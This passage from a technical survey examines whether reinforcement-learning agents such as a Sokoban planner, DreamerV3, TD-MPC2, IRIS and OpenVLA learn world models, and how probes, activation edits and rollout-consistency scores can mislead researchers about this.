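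$$h' = h + \varepsilon\,(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{up}}).$$

The gap between the two logits then changes by

$$(w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{up}}) \cdot (h' - h) = \varepsilon\,\|w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{up}}\|^2,$$

which is positive whenever $\varepsilon$ is positive and the rows differ. A large enough $\varepsilon$ always puts "right" ahead of "up". Pushing $h$ along $w_{\text{right}}$ alone likewise raises the logit for "right" by $\varepsilon\|w_{\text{right}}\|^2$. If the head's rows are linearly independent, as random rows almost always are when there are more hidden units than actions, some edit produces any list of logits one likes.

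This is the same edit that Taufeeque and colleagues used, except that the head replaces the probe. At the last hidden layer, the head is already a perfect linear probe for the action scores. Editing along its rows works in every network, including an untrained one, so a researcher could report perfect decoding and control of an agent that had learned nothing.

Editing an earlier layer can also be uninformative if the edited variable only encodes the next action. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found four channels in the third recurrent layer that spread the next action across the whole board, just before the final layers read it. (A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square.) Editing these channels changed the action as intended 99.7% of the time, the highest success rate in the study, but this shows only where the network stores a decision it has already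 made.

The corridor experiment is more informative despite its lower success rate. The researchers edited the network's representation of where the agent would walk later, and they made the edit several nonlinear steps before the logits. They predicted a push that was not part of the edit and that the linear head did not guarantee.

### When the probe works and the edit doesn't

In the 2024 results on hard levels, the probe for which box the agent would move next had an F1 of 74%, but editing that variable changed the action as intended only 5.5% of the time.

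Bush and colleagues' best single-square probe for box pushes was in layer 2, with an average F1 of 0.92. But in their corridor levels, when they used that probe's vectors in layer 2 to try to make the agent push the box away from the entrance, the edits did no better than random ones. In the long-push levels, box edits in the same layer had worked 73% of the time. So the effect of an edit can depend on the situation as well as on the layer and the variable.

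A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), describes a more extreme case. Two agents in a small gridworld had to reach different goals through three corridors, and neither was told the other's goal. A probe on one agent's memory identified its partner's corridor with an F1 of 0.34 at the start, which is chance, and 0.90 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's vectors to the memory barely changed what the agent did. The post compares the probe only with chance, and by the fifth step the partner's position may already have revealed its corridor. The agents also shared weights, which makes it harder to interpret the result as one agent's model of another.

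Why would a direction that predicts a variable so well have so little effect? A probe looks for whatever predicts the variable best, and the policy may read something else. Suppose a variable $s$ is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two units carry noisy copies of it:

$$u_1 = s + n_1, \qquad u_2 = s + n_2.$$

The independent noise terms $n_1$ and $n_2$ have variances of $1$ and $\tfrac14$. The policy reads only $u_1$, and no later layer reads $u_2$. The linear probe with the lowest squared error is

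$$\hat s = \tfrac16 u_1 + \tfrac23 u_2,$$

which gives the unused unit four times as much weight because it is less noisy.

If $s$ really changed from $-1$ to $1$, both units would rise by 2, and the probe's output would rise by $\tfrac53$. The smallest edit with the same effect on the probe raises $u_1$ by 0.59 and $u_2$ by 2.35. The probe's output changes as much as it would if $s$ had fully reversed, but the change that reaches the policy is less than a third of what a real reversal would produce. If $u_2$ had no noise, the probe would give $u_1$ no weight, and the edit would have no effect on behaviour.

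The example also shows why the weights that read a variable differ from the displacement that changes it. Yao, Li and Liu draw this distinction for linear representations in general. Here the right displacement is $(2, 2)$, which the probe's weights alone don't determine.

For the same reason, a failed edit is weak evidence that the network ignores a variable. The edit may have used the wrong direction or been too weak, or the old value may have survived elsewhere. In Sokoban, editing one square leaves the rest of the old route in place on neighbouring squares. A very strong edit, however, can push the activations far outside their normal range and make the agent act at random.

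### Finding the plan and part of its transition rule in the weights

In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the plan in individual channels of the Sokoban network, without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and labelled 59 of them path channels. A typical path channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Erasing the values these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 58%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 11%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41%.

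Editing the channels also worked better than editing along the probes' directions. The best-case success rate rose from 21% to 53% for the agent's path and from 83% to 86% for box movements. Taufeeque and colleagues think this is because the probes had given weight to channels that were only correlated with the plan, much as in the two-unit example.

After locating the plan, the researchers examined the weights that extend it. Each channel updates through kernels, small grids of weights that combine information from a square and its neighbours. In a "push right" channel, the kernels pass activity one square to the right, where the push would move the box. Other kernels extend routes backwards from the targets or around corners. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route and can travel back along it until another route takes over.

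The kernels therefore encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a transition rule. This kind of evidence was missing for Othello-GPT, and here it comes from a network trained only for reward. Two interventions support this claim. Reversing the negative activity beside a wall stopped the network from abandoning the blocked route, and in one level its plan went through the wall. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, when it had previously failed on those larger than 15 by 15.

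In 2024, Taufeeque's group concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search among alternative plans, because they could find no values attached to competing plans. The later study found that routes compete at the same square until the most active one suppresses the others, which is closer to the search Bush and colleagues described.

These dynamics are nonlinear. Applying a kernel is a linear operation, but the network then passes the results through squashing functions and multiplies them together, and the competition between routes depends on these nonlinear steps. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main structures in four more networks trained from different random starting weights. All had the same grid-shaped design, which makes it easy to store a route as activity on squares, so other architectures may learn something different. Some of the original network's behaviour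 also remains unexplained, including how the agent decides when to switch from one box to another.

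## DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2: decodable state without accurate dynamics

The Sokoban agent had no separate component for predicting what happens next, so Taufeeque and colleagues had to look for its transition rule in the weights. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 each have a trained function that takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state, so researchers could compare its output with what the environment does. They found agents that earned high rewards despite poor predictions.

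Reinforcement-learning theory bears on the same question. It defines linear dynamics exactly and shows what they imply about an agent's values and policy.

### Linear dynamics imply linear values

A Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, where the probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, call such a process linear if each pair of a state $s$ and an action $a$ has a list of $d$ features, $\phi(s,a)$, that satisfies

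$$P_t(s' \mid s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\mu_t(s'), \qquad r_t(s,a) = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta_t.$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the reward. Each possible next state has a list of $d$ numbers, $\mu_t(s')$, and $\theta_t$ is a list of $d$ weights. If every action of a delivery robot ends either in the warehouse or in the street, two features are enough to describe the transitions. An action that ends in the warehouse three times out of four has the features $(0.75, 0.25)$.

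Let $Q^\pi_t(s,a)$ be the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards, and let $V^\pi_t(s)$ be the expected total for following $\pi$ from the start. Then

$$Q^\pi_t(s,a) = r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi_{t+1}(s') = \phi(s,a)\cdot\Bigl[\theta_t + \sum_{s'} \mu_t(s')\,V^\pi_{t+1}(s')\Bigr].$$

The bracket depends on the policy and the step, but not on $s$ or $a$. So every policy's action values are linear in $\phi$, however complicated $V^\pi$ is.

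An optimal policy picks the action with the highest optimal value in each state, so it also follows from a linear function of the features. A policy network's head has the same form. Let $\phi(s,a)$ have one block per action, with the hidden vector $h(s)$ in the block for $a$ and zeros in the others. Apart from its bias, the logit for $a$ is then one fixed weight vector times $\phi(s,a)$. Linear dynamics therefore imply linear values and a linear policy, but inferring a linear world model from a linear head requires the converse.

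### Why the converse fails

Linear values are a weaker condition than linear dynamics. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Is Feasible for Linearly Realizable MDPs with Limited Revisiting* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) points this out for the values of the optimal policy. *Online RL in Linearly $q^\pi$-Realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and Szepesvári, 2023) shows that even linear values for every policy do not imply linear dynamics.

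A small example has two rooms. In the first room, going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while going right gives 0.5 and leads to the second room. There, either action gives 0.5 and ends the episode. A single feature equals 1 for both actions in the first room and 0.5 for both actions in the second. Under every policy, each action's value equals its feature, so all the values are linear in the feature. But left and right share the same feature even though left ends the episode and right leads to the second room, so no function of the feature, linear or otherwise, can predict the next state.

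Weisz and colleagues trace the failure to states like the second room, where the choice of action makes no difference to the value. Suppose instead that actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ have different values in some state $s'$. Take two policies that are identical except that $\pi_1$ chooses $a_1$ in $s'$ and $\pi_2$ chooses $a_2$. One step earlier, their values differ only through the chance of reaching $s'$:

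$$Q^{\pi_1}_t(s,a) - Q^{\pi_2}_t(s,a) = P_t(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[Q_{t+1}(s',a_1) - Q_{t+1}(s',a_2)\bigr].$$

If both values on the left are linear in $\phi$, so is their difference. The bracket is a nonzero constant, so the transition probability must be linear in $\phi$ too. Jin and colleagues use the same subtraction in a related proof. In the two-room example, however, the bracket is zero, so the equation does not constrain the probability of reaching the second room.

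Linear values can imply linear dynamics under two demanding conditions. The choice of action must matter in every state, and the same features must give linear values for every policy, which is close to the standard that Bellemare and colleagues set for a good representation. The linear head of a trained value network shows only that one set of values is linear in the network's features, which is true by construction.

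*Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) constructs environments in which the optimal policy is exactly linear in known features, with a clear margin, and the learner knows every transition but not the rewards. Any algorithm that reliably finds a near-optimal policy there still needs on the order of $\min(2^T, 2^d)$ trials, where $T$ is the episode length.

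### One-hot features make every finite problem linear

The definition of a linear process also places no restriction on environments with finitely many states and actions if $\phi$ can be chosen freely, as Jin and colleagues note. Each state-action pair can have its own feature, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The entry of $\mu_t(s')$ for a pair is then the probability that the pair leads to $s'$, and the entry of $\theta_t$ is the pair's reward.

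A 5 by 5 gridworld with four actions needs 100 such features. The same method works for a transition table filled in at random. This is the lookup table from the earlier gridworld network, with transition probabilities instead of action scores.

The claim is stronger when $d$ is small, because the table of transition probabilities then has rank at most $d$. In the gridworld, each of the 25 cells is the certain destination of some move, so the table has rank 25 and at least 25 features are needed. The two coordinates $x$ and $y$ are therefore too few, even though a step to the right adds 1 to $x$ unless there is a wall. So a process can have nearly linear dynamics in its coordinates without being a linear Markov decision process in them.

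### What a faithful latent world model has to do

*Understanding the limits of latent world models*, an October 2026 study by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, sets a standard for learned dynamics that doesn't mention linearity. The model has an encoder, which computes a latent state $z_t$ from the observations and actions so far, and a learned transition function $\hat f$. It is faithful if two things hold once the encoder has seen enough of the episode:

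- Predicting in latent space agrees with taking a real step and encoding the result, so $\hat f(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1}$.
- Different environment states never share a latent state.

The standard needs both requirements, because a constant latent state would meet the one on prediction, and a copy of the true state with an arbitrary transition function would meet the one on keeping states distinct. It is stricter than most tasks require, since a model that leaves out the colour of a wall fails even if colour is irrelevant to the task. This matters less in the study's test tasks, where three to six numbers describe the whole state.

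To measure the quality of the predictions, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of a recorded episode and apply $\hat f$ repeatedly to the recorded actions, without showing the model any further observations. After $k$ steps they compare the prediction $\hat z_{e,k}$ for each episode $e$ with the latent state $z_{e,k}$ that the encoder computes from the real observations. Their score, latent rollout consistency, is the share of variance that the predictions explain:

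$$\mathrm{LRC}(k) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \|z_{e,k} - \hat z_{e,k}\|^2}{\sum_e \|z_{e,k} - \bar z_k\|^2},$$

where $\bar z_k$ is the average latent state at step $k$. A perfect model scores 100%, and one that always predicts the average scores zero.

A constructed case shows why a probe can't replace this score. In CartPole swing-up, a cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. A planner tries 50 random action sequences in a copy of the simulator, picks the best one and carries out its first action. The planner's latent state is the true state (the cart's position, the sine and cosine of the pole's angle, and two velocities), so a linear probe can decode the true state perfectly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then added increasing amounts of noise to the copy's transitions. Linear decoding stayed perfect, while the rollout score and the reward fell together.

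They also scrambled the five numbers with an invertible nonlinear function and had the planner work in the scrambled coordinates. Linear probes then did badly even without noise, when the dynamics were exactly right. So good linear decoding is neither sufficient nor necessary for good dynamics.

A low rollout score shows that the encoder and the transition function don't fit together, but not which one causes the mismatch. With exact transitions and a noisy encoder, the score collapsed because small errors in the starting point grew with each step, although decoding stayed accurate and the reward could stay high.

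### High reward with poor rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained three kinds of model on CartPole, on swinging up a simple pendulum, and on Reacher, a two-joint arm. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards, values and its own next latent state, without reconstructing observations. LeWM learns only to predict its next latent state, with a penalty that stops all latent states from becoming alike, and a separate planner uses its predictions after training. One version of each model received the simulator's true state and another received images, with four training runs per combination. The test set for each task was 1,000 episodes of random actions.

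The table shows some of the CartPole results. Two of the models received a single image together with the true velocities, which an image alone can't supply. They received the velocities only when encoding real observations, not during rollouts. Velocity error is the error of a probe on the latent state, as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels. The maximum reward is about 1,000.

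| Model | Input | Velocity error | Rollout score, 10 steps | Rollout score, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 2.3% | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 1.2% | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | Image and velocities | 1.8% | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | True state | 0.7% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWM | Image and velocities | 1.3% | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

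When TD-MPC2 was given an image and velocities, it earned almost as much reward as with the true state, and a probe could read the velocities almost as accurately. Yet its predictions 30 steps ahead were barely better than always guessing the average. The standard image version, which saw three frames and no velocities, had a velocity error of 11.5% and scored only 29.6% on predictions 10 steps ahead.

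These probes had two hidden layers, so the table doesn't show that the velocities were linearly encoded. Linear decoding was perfect only in the constructed case.

LeWM shows the opposite mismatch, predicting well but earning little reward. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, so accuracy over 30 steps may not be enough to plan the whole movement. *world2vec* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for LeWM and offers another explanation. Rollout scores come from episodes of random actions, but a planner searches for unusual action sequences and reaches states that were rare in those episodes, where the predictions may be poor. For the paper's own model, which learns to predict many steps ahead, the rollout scores and planning results agreed.

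Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider repeated the test on episodes generated by each model's own controller, to check whether DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had scored low because they were tested on random actions, which their controllers would never take. The scores were the same or lower in every case except LeWM with images on Reacher. Some drop is unsurprising, because a trained controller visits a narrower range of states, which leaves less variance to explain. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also translated the predicted latent states into physical quantities and scored those instead. This raised the image-based models' scores somewhat but did not change the overall pattern.

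Missing velocities explain only part of the difficulty with images. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's true state through nonlinear layers before giving it to LeWM. The layers were invertible, so no information was lost, but LeWM solved the task only with zero or one layer, and its rollout scores fell as layers were added. Whether a model learns the dynamics can therefore depend on the coordinates used to represent the state.

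*Recovered or Memorized?* (2026) reports a more favourable result for TD-MPC2. It compared the agent's predictions for a pendulum with the simulator and found that they agreed under some conditions, most consistently 10 steps ahead. Because the comparison used a linear map with a constant to translate latent states into observations, it has the scrambled-state problem and could underrate a model that had learned the right dynamics in nonlinear coordinates.

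### Planning without the policy and value heads

TD-MPC2 can do well despite such poor predictions because it normally plans only three steps ahead. A policy head suggests actions, and a value head estimates all the reward after the third step, so the agent never has to rely on a long rollout.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy heads and had a planner use only the frozen latent dynamics. A small probe decoded each predicted latent state into physical quantities, and the planner chose actions that brought those quantities close to the goal. They varied the planning horizon from 1 to 75 steps.

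On the pendulum and CartPole, planning 10 or fewer steps ahead gave rewards close to those of random actions. When planning at least 20 to 50 steps ahead, agents trained on true states reached rewards of about 900, as good as the complete agent, while those trained on images levelled off at about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. On Reacher, planning a single step ahead was enough for a reward of about 950, and agents trained on images also solved the task.

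The agents trained on true states are a control, showing that the planner and its goal were good enough when the dynamics were accurate. The probe may have misread some latent states that had drifted far from its training data, but inaccurate dynamics probably caused most of the drop. In the complete agents, the policy and value heads had compensated for this inaccuracy.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that some of an agent's information about its environment may be in its policy and value networks, from which Letcher and colleagues recovered transitions. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited game states in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and recorded the value estimates of an agent trained only for reward. A diamond is worth something only to a player with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of cases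 the network gave a higher value to the state with both than to any version missing one or both. Its estimates therefore reflect a rule of the game, but a network can learn which combinations lead to reward without computing any next state.

The mismatch between reward and prediction also appears in a much larger agent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a published version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, trained on the true states of 30 control tasks with 11 different bodies. Across the tasks, reward and the 30-step rollout score had a rank correlation of $-0.11$, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

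Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest correlation, and the tasks differ in many other ways. The results on individual tasks are more informative. On most walking tasks, the agent earned close to the maximum reward with a rollout score near zero. Rollout scores were lower for bodies with more complicated states (rank correlation $-0.53$). On simple tasks such as the pendulum, the predictions stayed accurate for a long time.

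All of these are deterministic control tasks. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model. They don't claim that every latent world model has the same faults.

### Game state in IRIS and DIAMOND

The results for IRIS and DIAMOND, the two learned Atari simulators that Zhang probed, look more encouraging. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from a random image. The table shows how much of the variance in the ball's position a probe explained at the best layer. (For Pong, the figures are for the ball's position in general.)

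| Variable | IRIS, linear probe | IRIS, nonlinear probe | DIAMOND, linear probe | DIAMOND, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, horizontal | 85% | 91% | 81% | 91% |
| Breakout, vertical | 58% | 59% | 57% | 63% |
| Pong | 97% | 99.5% | 98% | 99% |

Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so the encoding is close to linear at these layers. But in one of DIAMOND's later layers, a nonlinear probe explained 91% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while a linear probe did worse than always guessing the average position.

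In Breakout, a linear probe on the part of IRIS that compresses single frames explained 83% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position. A probe on the transformer, which does the predicting, explained 85%. The probe results therefore mostly concern how IRIS represents a frame rather than its dynamics. Zhang suggests that the transformer may handle changes over time but acknowledges that probes on single frames can't fully test this.

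Zhang also intervened on IRIS, shifting the activations in one layer along each probe's direction. Larger shifts changed the predicted next tokens more, with correlations of at least 0.96. This shows that the predictions are sensitive to those directions. But Zhang measured only the size of the change, not whether the predicted ball moved the way the edit implied, and didn't compare the results with shifts along random directions, which had mattered in Sokoban.

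All of this is consistent with the results for DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, because Zhang didn't measure whether predictions stay accurate over many steps. IRIS and DIAMOND may well have learned good dynamics. Agents trained on these models' predictions play Atari games well, which is the same kind of evidence that Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom simulator provides. But a linear probe for the ball's current position would give the same result even if the model predicted the next frame incorrectly.

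### OpenVLA and prediction under a single policy

OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements of a robot's hand. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations and has no component for predicting the future. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) looked for a transition rule in its activations.

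Finding the current scene there would prove little, since the network receives it as input. Predicting the next scene would be almost as easy, because one step changes very little. They therefore trained probes to predict the change in the scene. If $e_t$ is OpenVLA's embedding of the image at time $t$, averaged over all parts of the image, the target was

$$\Delta e = e_{t+K} - e_t$$

for $K$ of 1, 3, 10 and 30 steps. As a baseline, they trained probes to predict the same change from $e_t$ alone. The data came from 400 episodes in four sets of household-style tasks.

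The best probes on the activations explained 9% to 18% of the variance one step ahead and 52% to 67% at 30 steps, depending on the set. They beat the baseline in every set and at every distance. The middle layers generally worked best. An early version of OpenVLA gave weaker results. Linear probes usually scored higher than nonlinear ones, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. Also, 400 episodes may be too few to train a nonlinear probe well.

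So OpenVLA's layers compute something about the coming change that a probe can't easily get from the embedding. The comparison is a little indirect, because in 12 of the 16 cases the best probe received the embedding as well as the activations. The target is also the network's own description of the scene rather than an independently defined variable such as the position of a cup. There were no interventions, so the information may not affect the robot's behaviour.

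There is a more basic limit to what the experiment can show about dynamics. The recordings contain whatever the demonstrator did next, and the probe never has to predict the result of doing something else. Molinari and colleagues are explicit that their theory concerns a system under one fixed policy $\pi$. In such a system, the chance of each next state is an average over the actions that the policy would choose:

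$$P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a).$$

One can know this average perfectly without knowing the separate effect of any action. The earlier cart is an example. It follows $x' = ax + bu$, and its controller always pushes with $u = -0.618x$. If $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, the next position is $0.382x$. If $a = 1.618$ and $b = 2$, it is $1.618x - 1.236x$, which is also $0.382x$. A probe trained on either cart would learn the same rule and predict every position correctly. But if the controller stopped pushing, the first cart would stay where it was, while the second cart's distance from its target would grow by 62% at every step.

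Molinari and colleagues attribute the better scores at 30 steps to a clearer signal, since noise dominates the change over a single step. The policy's habits may also contribute, because they can make the distant future easy to predict. A robot halfway through picking up a mug will probably be holding it 30 steps later, and a network that encodes the robot's progress through the task can support that prediction without representing what each movement does.

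The rollout test on DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 is harder to pass because it uses random actions and gives the model each action as an input. A model that had learned only the usual consequences of its own policy would score badly. Researchers could test OpenVLA in a similar way by making the robot carry out different movements from the same scene. The activations before the movement would be identical each time, so a probe would need the movement as a second input. Its score would be evidence about OpenVLA only if it beat a probe given the movement and the raw embedding.
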